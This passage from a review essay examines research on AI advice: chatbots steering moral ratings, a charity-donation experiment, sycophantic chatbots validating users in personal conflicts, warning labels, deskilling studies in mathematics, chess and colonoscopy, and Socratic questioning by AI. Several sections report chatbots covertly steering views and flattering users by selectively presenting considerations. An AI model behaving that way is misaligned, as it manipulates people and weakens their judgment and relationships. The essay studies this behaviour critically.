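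The shifts lasted longer in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, which tested a chatbot instructed to change people's moral ratings. On a nine-point scale of immorality, the chatbot raised low ratings from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and lowered high ratings from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 7.0, but these further changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The effects grew only on a standardized measure, so the study is good evidence that the shifts lasted but not that they became stronger.

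The design makes it hard to tell how much of the change was persuasion. The chatbot raised ratings below five and lowered those above five, so it nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something twice. The researchers report that further checks ruled out this explanation. But the control chatbot discussed non-moral matters, so we can't separate the effect of the steering from the effect of discussing a case at all. The claim that people didn't notice the steering is based on their finding both chatbots equally likable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because someone can notice that a chatbot is taking sides and still like it.

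### A donation with real money

None of these decisions cost anyone anything. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without a discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

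On seven-point scales, people rated the AI much higher than the human advisors for rationality (5.8 against 4.5) and trustworthiness (5.6 against 4.4). The AI also wrote about eight times as many words and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. Yet people who had talked to the AI planned to donate £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, though these differences could be due to chance.

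That doesn't establish that the AI had no effect compared with no advice. The data are only about 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence. An average can also stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. But people mostly kept to the plans they had stated before the conversation, and those plans explain roughly two-thirds of the variation in what they finally chose to give.

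### Why the donations hardly changed

Real stakes may explain this. Changing your mind about an imaginary trolley has no consequences for you, but every extra pound for malaria nets comes out of a prize you might win. Still, advice can influence people when real money is involved. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people lied more for profit after AI advice that encouraged dishonesty. However, that advice gave people an excuse to take money, whereas following advice to donate means giving it up.

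A better explanation is that ChatGPT had no instructions to push anyone in a particular direction. In the other experiments, the researchers chose the verdict or the direction of persuasion, but Maier and colleagues only described the decision to ChatGPT and asked it to stay on topic. Without a set direction, it adapted to the user. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an amount only 64 percent of the time, and those suggestions averaged about £37. The human advisors who named an amount suggested about £36. Neither figure is far above what people gave without advice, so even those who followed the advice exactly would not have changed their donations much.

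An advisor's answers to test questions can be a poor guide to its influence. A researcher who had asked ChatGPT about the donation in isolation would have expected it to make people much more generous. To separate the effect of the stakes from that of the instructions, researchers could repeat the lottery with one chatbot told to argue for donating everything and another told to argue for keeping it all.

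The experiment also shows that people's ratings are a poor measure of how much advice influenced them. People advised by the AI said it had changed their minds somewhat more than people advised by a human did, but the two groups' donations didn't differ. A third of those with a human advisor didn't believe the advisor was human, and the gap in ratings disappeared when they were excluded. Krügel's participants, by contrast, underestimated the advice's influence, saying it had hardly affected them. Researchers therefore need to compare people who got different advice instead of asking them whether it mattered. Likewise, readers who rate AI advice highly won't necessarily act on it.

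### When the advisor follows the user

Sycophancy is the opposite failure from deference, because the advisor adopts the user's verdict. If the woman starts at 40 and the chatbot agrees, the weight of its advice is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. She stays at 40 and seems to have made up her own mind, but the chatbot's agreement may have made her much surer and less likely to ask anyone else.

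A chatbot can do this without openly agreeing with her. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures sycophancy by whether a chatbot gives more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. If the woman leans towards silence, the chatbot could mention the divorce, the years of friendship and the small sum involved, then add one line saying that her manager might be affected. Everything it tells her may be true, but the selection favors what she already wanted to do. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o on 30 tasks and also had a language model rate the conversations for flattery and agreement. On average, both ratings also showed sycophancy.

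In the donation experiment, 87 percent of AI advisors at least implicitly affirmed the user's plan, compared with 47 percent of human advisors. Hardly any advisors, human or AI, challenged the user outright. Earlier comparisons took most of their human answers from Reddit, where people like to argue, so they may have made chatbots look more sycophantic than they are. Maier and colleagues avoided this problem by giving humans and the AI the same task. Users noticed that the AI agreed with them more, but the more sycophantic they found an advisor, human or AI, the less manipulative they thought it was.

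### Flattery in personal conflicts

The main evidence that flattery does harm comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026). The study began with 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users judged that they had. On average, eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases.

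The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read an AI response that either defended them or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were two to three times as large in the imagined conflicts. People still rated the sycophantic responses 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be why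 people were less willing to make amends.

These experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one and had no group without a chatbot. So part of the gap might arise because the non-sycophantic version made people less sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. In one of its studies, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. But people can become surer that they are right without blaming the other person more, so the two findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people said they were willing to do, so we don't know how many later apologized.

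Conversations about real conflicts are closer to how people use chatbots than trolley problems are. They also suggest that a chatbot may influence people more when it agrees with them than when it opposes them. Most of Wolff's participants resisted advice that contradicted their first choice, but few people have any reason to resist a chatbot that tells them they were right.

### Whether a warning helps

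If people followed flattering advice only because they mistook it for an objective opinion, a warning should reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some in this last group were also warned that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

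The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but they didn't reliably make people less sure they were in the right or more willing to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings didn't change.

The contrast is less sharp than the title implies, because all the effects were small. For example, the shorter warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.08. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the true effects may be about equal. Neither warning came close to eliminating the one-point difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

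In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people easily told highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, and the difference they saw in uncritical agreement was larger in moral conversations than in personal ones. Failing to notice flattery therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem. A user can know that a chatbot flatters everyone and still think it happens to be right about her. Ibrahim and colleagues propose changing the chatbot, for instance by having it present several perspectives or ask questions before it validates anything. Separate experiments are needed to test whether questions help people reason better.

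### Advice and blame

Advice can also change how other people judge someone's actions. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra let evaluators spend their own money to punish people who had made real selfish or generous decisions. Before deciding, some of these people had read advice from a human or an AI. Evaluators punished selfish behavior less if the advice had encouraged it, and more if the person had ignored advice to be generous.

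The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from a human or an AI, although evaluators thought selfish people were more responsible for their actions if they had followed an AI. Blaming a chatbot's advice therefore seems to work about as well as blaming a colleague's. This gives someone who wants to act selfishly an extra reason to consult a chatbot that tends to agree with her, and she can keep quiet about the advice if it is generous.

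## Whether people judge worse once the AI is taken away

To find out whether a year of asking a chatbot would make the woman in sales worse at judging, researchers would have to test her without it, let her use it for a year, then take it away and test her again. Anyone's judgment can change in a year, so they would also have to subtract the change in a control group without a chatbot, as Gaessler and Piezunka did with Soviet chess players. They should assign the chatbot at random, because people who choose to use one may already differ from those who don't.

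If the people with the chatbot do worse in this comparison, there are several possible explanations. The woman may have lost a skill, in which case she would do worse than on her own first test. She may have failed to acquire one, in which case she would do about as well as before while the control group improved. Or she may be as capable as ever but make less effort because she is used to help, in which case she should recover once she has a reason to try, or after a few weeks without the chatbot. Vallor's argument is about skill, so a brief drop in effort would give it little support.

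### Learning mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) reports a randomized experiment in high-school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish school took part in the fall of 2023. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints but not the answer, and a control group had no AI. Everyone then took a test without AI.

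KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 percent worse on the test. Those with the hint version solved 127 percent more practice problems and scored about the same as the control group. A teacher who saw only the practice sessions would have thought the hint version very effective, when it had only avoided the drop in test scores seen with the ordinary chatbot.

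The students were still learning the material, so this is evidence that they failed to acquire skill, not that they lost it. The same is true of most randomized experiments in this area. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. Professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz and were not significantly faster. In another experiment, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned.

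Some of these deficits last. In *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, André Barcaui gave students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. According to the review, there were 120 students, and those who had used ChatGPT scored 11 percentage points lower.

A much larger study, by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, followed 26,811 Chinese pupils for 30 months. AI users' scores in closed-book exams fell by 20 percent, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026). The researchers observed pupils' AI use instead of assigning it, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis adjusted for other differences. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that the estimated loss shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025. It also shrank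 among a fixed group of early users, which suggests that pupils and teachers partly adapted.

### Help on demand in chess

Chess players who want to improve have a strong reason to work out moves themselves. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a randomized experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, in which more than 200 chess club members trained on the same app for 12 weeks. The app alerted all of them when a position contained an important opportunity, without naming the move. If they missed it, the app showed and explained the move afterwards. Half the players could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

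Players without the help button improved by 64 percent and players with it by 30 percent. Those with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They also played 24 percent fewer training games, and many said that using the button made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24 percent fewer would have reduced the gain from 64 percent to about 49. So playing fewer games probably explains less than half of the gap, and the rest comes from what players did during their games.

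The harm came from getting help with problems that were difficult but within a player's reach. Help with trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. Strong players overused the help button as much as weak ones, though the most motivated players were harmed less. Players knew that the help wouldn't prepare them to play without it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, one player says, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." The gap remained several weeks after training ended.

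Both groups still improved. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, points out that both learned more than club members who took no part in the study. Those members were not a randomized control group, and they may have been less keen. But the comparison suggests that even players who overused the AI learned more than they would have without training on the app. Similarly, someone who discusses a moral dilemma with a chatbot may learn less than if she had worked through it alone, but more than if she had never thought about it.

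### Less skill or less effort

People can do worse within minutes of losing AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked on fractions in two experiments and answered reading questions in the third. One group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

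| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they instead used a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

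People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so lost skill can't explain these results. The control group had more practice just before the test, which may explain part of the gap. Another part is due to people giving up more often after using the AI. Skipping explains only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped. But they may also have tried less hard on the problems they answered.

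Glessmer objects that participants were paid the same however long they took, so they had little reason to work hard once the AI was gone. The control group had equally little reason to work hard, but had not just learned how little work the task could take. This is a good reason to doubt that the effect would last, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people only immediately afterwards.

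How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent among those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77 percent in the control group. All three groups had done about equally well at the start. But those with access chose how to use the AI, and someone impatient to finish will both ask for answers and skip problems.

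The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Afterwards, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The researchers randomly varied the cost of help, but people chose whether to ask for it, so the two groups may already have differed.

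### Doctors who use AI on some days

None of these experiments tests whether experts lose a skill they have had for years. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 27.6 years of experience, at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

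In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. This drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening program, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Detection rates also fell most at the centers where they had been highest, which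 would happen if those high rates had been partly luck.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, we would expect their results with AI to be above the old level. They were below it, which suggests that workload or the mix of patients had made detection rarer in general. Budzyń and colleagues instead think trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive.

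A Norwegian study reached a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least five millimeters:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
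|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse after AI than before it. This study also compares periods, and it has no control group. The less experienced doctors gained over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss of skill.

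Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If doctors look less carefully because they are used to having AI as a backup, the effect may fade once they stop using it. That would mean their effort or attention had dropped, not that they had lost skill. But the experienced Norwegians got no measurable help from AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

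Two other studies also suggest that doctors don't lose skill, though neither is randomized. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese center for three years and found that detection without AI did not decline. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in independent examinations than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

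Good randomized evidence shows that getting answers on demand slows learning, but the evidence that AI makes experts lose what they already know is weak. The colonoscopy result is still worth taking seriously because finding growths depends on noticing what nobody has pointed out, and the woman at the charity dinner needs a similar ability.

### Surveys of AI use and critical thinking

Surveys by Gerlich (2025) and by Lee and colleagues (2025) link AI use with weaker critical thinking or less mental effort. Ferdman cites both as evidence that reliance on AI erodes critical thinking, but Liu and colleagues more accurately describe this kind of evidence as largely correlational.

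The causation could run the other way, which is called reverse causation. People who dislike hard thinking have more reason to hand it to a chatbot, so heavy users might score lower even if AI had no effect on anyone. A third factor can produce the same pattern. For example, someone with too much work and too little sleep may both use AI more and think less carefully.

Selection can also make AI use look beneficial. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. They found that players tended to ask for AI feedback after successes, and that feedback on successes made their later play worse, while feedback on failures made it better. But stronger players asked for feedback more often, so someone surveying the players might have concluded that it makes people good at chess.

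A survey that measured the same people repeatedly could show whether heavier AI use came before the decline, but it could not rule out that something else, such as a new job, had caused both.

### Near misses in moral judgment

No published study appears to have measured people's unaided moral judgment before and after a period of AI advice and compared them with people who received no AI advice. Ferdman cites Budzyń and colleagues' study as a source for a group of healthcare harms that includes weakened moral judgment, but that study measured only the detection of growths.

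Other studies come close to testing this. The lasting shifts reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* were changes in opinion, not skill. Tossell and colleagues describe a "moral rebound" among cadets who followed a robot's advice and later abandoned it, and see this as protection against AI influence. But a cadet who returns to his first verdict may not be any better at judging the next case.

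*Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement* tested what people learned from a chatbot that teaches classical philosophy. Both the chatbot and reading improved their comprehension of moral concepts. Comprehension is closer to skill in moral judgment, but someone may understand what a conflict of interest is and still fail to notice one in daily life.

Researchers have already run experiments with most of the features needed to test this. *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* tested a four-week ethics course by randomly assigning whole groups of students to take it or not. Students who took the course scored 0.75 standard deviations higher on ethical judgment afterwards and kept part of the gain four weeks later. The same design would work with a chatbot in place of the course.

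### A trial of moral deskilling

A trial could recruit people in their first year as managers, who have to decide whom to credit, whom to report and whom to dismiss before they have had much practice. It would last six months and divide participants at random into four groups:

1. People who judge one realistic case a week with a chatbot that recommends an option and gives reasons.
2. People who judge the same cases with a chatbot that only asks questions.
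3. People who judge the same cases alone.
4. People who get no cases and just go on with their jobs.

The fourth group is there because of the chess experiment. Judging a case a week is more moral practice than most people get, so people with a chatbot might end up judging worse than those who judge alone, but better than they would have without the weekly cases.

Everyone would take a test without AI at the start, after six months, and again three months later. Graders who did not know which group each participant was in would score her answers to new cases on what she noticed, how well she explained her view and how consistent she was, but not on her verdict. One task should not look like an ethics test. For example, participants could check a folder of contracts and expense claims for mistakes, with a conflict of interest hidden among them.

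A randomly chosen half of each group would get a bonus for thorough answers. If chatbot users did worse only without the bonus, they had been making less effort. The three-month test would show whether any loss faded. Participants with a chatbot should also judge some cases with its help, because the argument for recommendations is partly about the answers people give with that help.

The groups have to be large. A common rule of thumb for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference is:

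People per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations. The gap in Liu and colleagues' second experiment was 0.2, and detecting a gap that small would require 400 people per group, or 1,600 in all. Some participants in any group would probably also use ordinary chatbots, which would make any effect look smaller.

Each view about AI advisors could fail this trial:

| View | Result that would count against it |
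|---|---|
| AI should recommend what to do | People judge no better with the recommending chatbot than alone, or end up worse without it than people who got no cases |
| AI should ask questions | People who used the questioning chatbot later judge no better alone than people who never had one |
| Moral skill decays when AI does the judging | People who used the recommending chatbot later judge as well alone as people who never had one, including on the hidden conflict of interest |

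People who favor AI recommendations and put little value on unaided judgment could accept a loss of skill, but not a failure to improve the answers people give with AI. People who think AI erodes skill could reply that six months is too short, but that is less convincing for new managers, who are still learning this part of their job. With 400 people per group, finding no difference would not rule out a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations, which would add up if it happened every six months.

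## Whether questioning by an AI improves moral reasoning

The largest trials of Socratic AI last only minutes and cover politics rather than participants' own dilemmas. They are still relevant because many political questions, such as when to permit abortion, are also moral ones.

### Questions about guns, abortion and voting

In *Beyond argumentation* (2025), Enríquez reports two preregistered experiments with about 5,000 participants, run on deliberation.io, an open-source platform for public discussion. Organizers can combine the platform's modules, which include opinion scales, votes on other people's comments and an AI that asks Socratic questions (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, *DELIBERATION.IO*, 2025).

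The first experiment asked whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns. Participants marked their position on a scale from −5 to +5. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered five conditions:

| Condition | What participants did | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered an AI's open questions about their view and their reasons | |
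| Reflective writing | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI | That thinking the issue over is enough |
| Emotional regulation | Discussed their feelings about the issue with an AI | That calming down is enough |
| Grammar correction | Had an AI improve their wording but not their argument | That using an AI or writing clearly is enough |
| Waiting | Waited for two minutes | That a pause is enough |

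The AI was supposed to ask for reasons without giving answers or its own opinions. The dialogue was very short, and the waiting time matched its average length.

People with extreme positions became more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than after reflective writing, emotional regulation or grammar correction. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, but that would happen in every condition, so it would not explain the difference. The planned sample of 1,500 was large enough to detect a difference of 6 to 10 percentage points in the share of people who shifted.

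The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions again moderated their views, most of all on abortion, where the two parties' supporters had already agreed most. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. But this experiment compared Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction, which doesn't make people think about the issues. So for these three issues, we can't tell whether the AI's questions did more than writing a paragraph would have.

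The people whose views changed most had been unsure of them, readily took cues from political leaders and seldom talked to supporters of the other party. Perhaps they had thought least about the issue and had the most to learn, or they may just have been the easiest to sway. Participants felt equally in control in all conditions, but this is only weak reassurance because in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, people underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had influenced them.

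After a month, the effects had partly faded, and they had hardly spread to issues the participants had not discussed with the AI. If people had learned to question their own reasons, we might expect some effect on other issues too. But two minutes of practice is very little, so this result is stronger evidence about this particular treatment than about Socratic AI in general.

### Why moderation isn't improvement

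An extreme view may be right. If the friend had stolen $2 million from a hospital and the woman in sales had been certain that she should report it, a chatbot that moved her from +5 to +2 would have made her judgment worse.

If questions help people reach whatever conclusion the reasons support, some people who start in the middle should end up at an extreme. People who start at an extreme can't show this shift, because they can only stay there or become more moderate.

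The members of a group can move closer together without reconsidering much. For example, four people with opinions at −5, −3, +3 and +5 might each move halfway to zero, ending up at −2.5, −1.5, +1.5 and +2.5. The group would end up at the same four positions if the person at −5 moved to +1.5, the person at +3 moved to −1.5, and the people at −3 and +5 moved to −2.5 and +2.5. In this second case, two people would have changed sides, which suggests more rethinking than if everyone had softened a little. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) proposes measuring this reshuffling, which ordinary measures of polarization don't detect. But random answers would also reshuffle a group, so reshuffling isn't evidence of better reasoning either.

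Another approach is to compare the opinion changes chatbots cause with those that follow good discussion among people. In a deliberative poll, citizens debate an issue in small groups and hear from experts. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses the results of such polls as a standard for judging chatbots' influence on 4,088 Americans across 65 policy questions. This standard is better than counting any shift towards the middle as progress, because citizens in a poll can also move away from the middle. It still assumes that the citizens' discussions led them in the right direction, but even a careful group can share a mistake.

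In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle and Bail (2023) put supporters and opponents of gun regulation into online conversations and gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-3. The assistant improved the conversations but did not change people's views on gun regulation.

To find out whether an AI's questions improve moral reasoning, researchers should measure what people notice, how consistent they are, and how they judge new cases without the AI. They could also count the reasons someone gives against her own view, and ask people who disagree with her whether she describes their view fairly.

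Enríquez's experiments provide some mixed evidence of this kind. According to an analysis of the conversations, people became more moderate because they considered more alternative perspectives, not because they argued better. This is disappointing because the thoughtfulness of people's arguments was registered as a main outcome. But considering other perspectives is also part of judging well, so someone who remembers to consider the manager has improved in one respect, even if her arguments about him are still poor.

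### Discussion after the AI has gone

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unaided reasoning. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to an AI that asked what they thought, which of their beliefs were knowledge and which were assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered much the same questions in writing, without AI. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed a policy in a group of three, with no AI present. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by police and an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

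The researchers scored each relevant message on seven qualities, such as how well it justified its claims and how respectfully it treated counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, which means about 62 percent of the AI groups scored above the typical video group. The AI groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those that had reflected in writing. Written reflection had no detectable effect on the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

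This suggests that having someone respond to your answers helps. A person writing alone can answer "How might an opponent reason?" with a caricature and move on, but a questioner can ask whether the opponent would accept that description.

The scores warrant caution for two reasons. First, the same Google model, Gemma 4, questioned the participants and scored their discussions, so it may have given higher scores to ways of talking that people had picked up from it. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another Google model and against human judgments of 108 messages, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. Second, the scale gives points for trying to build consensus. Someone who argues well for an unpopular position and refuses to compromise loses points, so the measure partly brings back the assumption that agreement is good.

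The opinion data are more reassuring:

| Activity before the discussion | Changed their rating during the activity | Average change by the end, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from an AI | 30.1% | 0.73 |
| Reflection in writing | 23.0% | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant video | 17.4% | 0.79 |

People who talked to the AI reconsidered earlier, but by the end their opinions had shifted no further than anyone else's, and in the same direction. If the AI had been steering them, they would probably have ended up with different opinions. The discussion improved without the AI shifting opinions further, so this is better evidence for Socratic AI than moderation is.

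The improvement appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. The AI's questions may therefore do more to prepare people to deal with opponents than to improve the judgments they make alone. That preparation could still be useful to the woman in sales, who will have to talk to her friend. But the participants discussed the same policy they had just considered with the AI, all within a half-hour session. The experiment didn't test whether they would reason better about a different policy a month later.

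### Intellectual humility

Mahjabin and Baten (2026) found a longer-lasting effect in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*. They randomly assigned 400 people to either a Socratic dialogue about intellectual humility (recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong) or an unrelated conversation of the same length. In the dialogue, the AI explained the concept, asked people to apply it to situations, and then asked them for examples from their own lives.

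People who had the dialogue rated themselves more humble afterwards. They gained 0.19 points more than the control group on a seven-point scale, or 0.46 standard deviations. About 15 percent of them improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with about 5 percent of the control group. The difference in average gains was just as large two weeks later.

The effect lasted longer than most effects of such short conversations, but it was measured with a questionnaire about humility, the quality the AI had taught. People who have just learned why humility is valuable know which answers look good, and they may still remember two weeks later. The control group learned nothing about humility, so a plain lecture might have worked as well as the questions. Researchers could compare the dialogue with a lecture, and then test whether people who had the dialogue ask for the other side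 of a story before they judge it.

### Ethics training and critical thinking classes

Trials in classrooms are longer or closer to ordinary teaching, but most are small. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that led small groups through role-play and discussion. Participants' scores rose by 1.43 standard deviations for noticing ethical issues and by 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. These gains are very large, about twice those of the randomized four-week ethics course for university students. But the study compared the same people's survey answers before and after, so it can't separate the AI's effect from that of the discussion. One person quoted in the results credited "just having the chance to discuss ethics".

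People have also tried Socratic dialogue in professional training without an AI. Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, studied a session in a bank's transaction monitoring department. Only seven people took part, including data scientists and legal specialists, so the session illustrates the method more than it tests it.

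*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) found no measurable gain in critical thinking after a semester of working with a Socratic AI. Fourteen American undergraduates in a statistics course used ChatGPT every week, instructed to act as a Socratic partner. The students were supposed to think for themselves first, then consult it, then report how their thinking had changed. By the end, they felt much more confident about statistics and AI. On a standard critical-thinking test, however, their average percentile went from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions, stayed at 36 for evaluating arguments, and went from 33 to 37 for recognizing assumptions. None of these changes is distinguishable from chance.

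With 14 students and no control group, the study could reliably have detected only a very large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a smaller but useful improvement. The students' confidence rose without any sign of better reasoning on the test, which shows that their own impressions could be misleading.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) had a control group but did not test the students without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students at four Swiss secondary schools to use one of two chatbots while writing an essay on whether AI changes what it means to learn. One, called MAIKE, looked for weaknesses in the student's argument and asked about them. The other was a general tutor using the same language model. Both had instructions not to supply answers or text.

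About 40 percent of the students improved their essays. MAIKE's users discussed ideas more than the other chatbot's users did, and switched more often between discussing and editing. Students who used ideas from the conversation in their revisions tended to improve more, but this may be because stronger students do both. The study is too small to show that the two chatbots were equally good. Students also had access to a chatbot while writing their final essays.

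Favero and colleagues also describe more favorable results. In a study by Namaziandost and Teng, students who used a Socratic agent gained more in critical thinking and argumentation than students who used an ordinary chatbot or no AI. Wang compared a questioning assistant for second-language essays with feedback from teachers and classmates. Students who used the assistant improved more in using evidence and dealing with counterarguments, though not in how they stated their position. The assistant took its questions from a prepared list, so a simple questioner may be enough to help with some parts of an argument.

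### Tutors in subjects with right answers

AI tutors have a better record in ordinary courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) is one example, and a much larger test than the small classroom studies of Socratic AI. But in Bastani and colleagues' trial, students who practiced with a hint-giving mathematics tutor did no better on the final test than those who practiced without AI.

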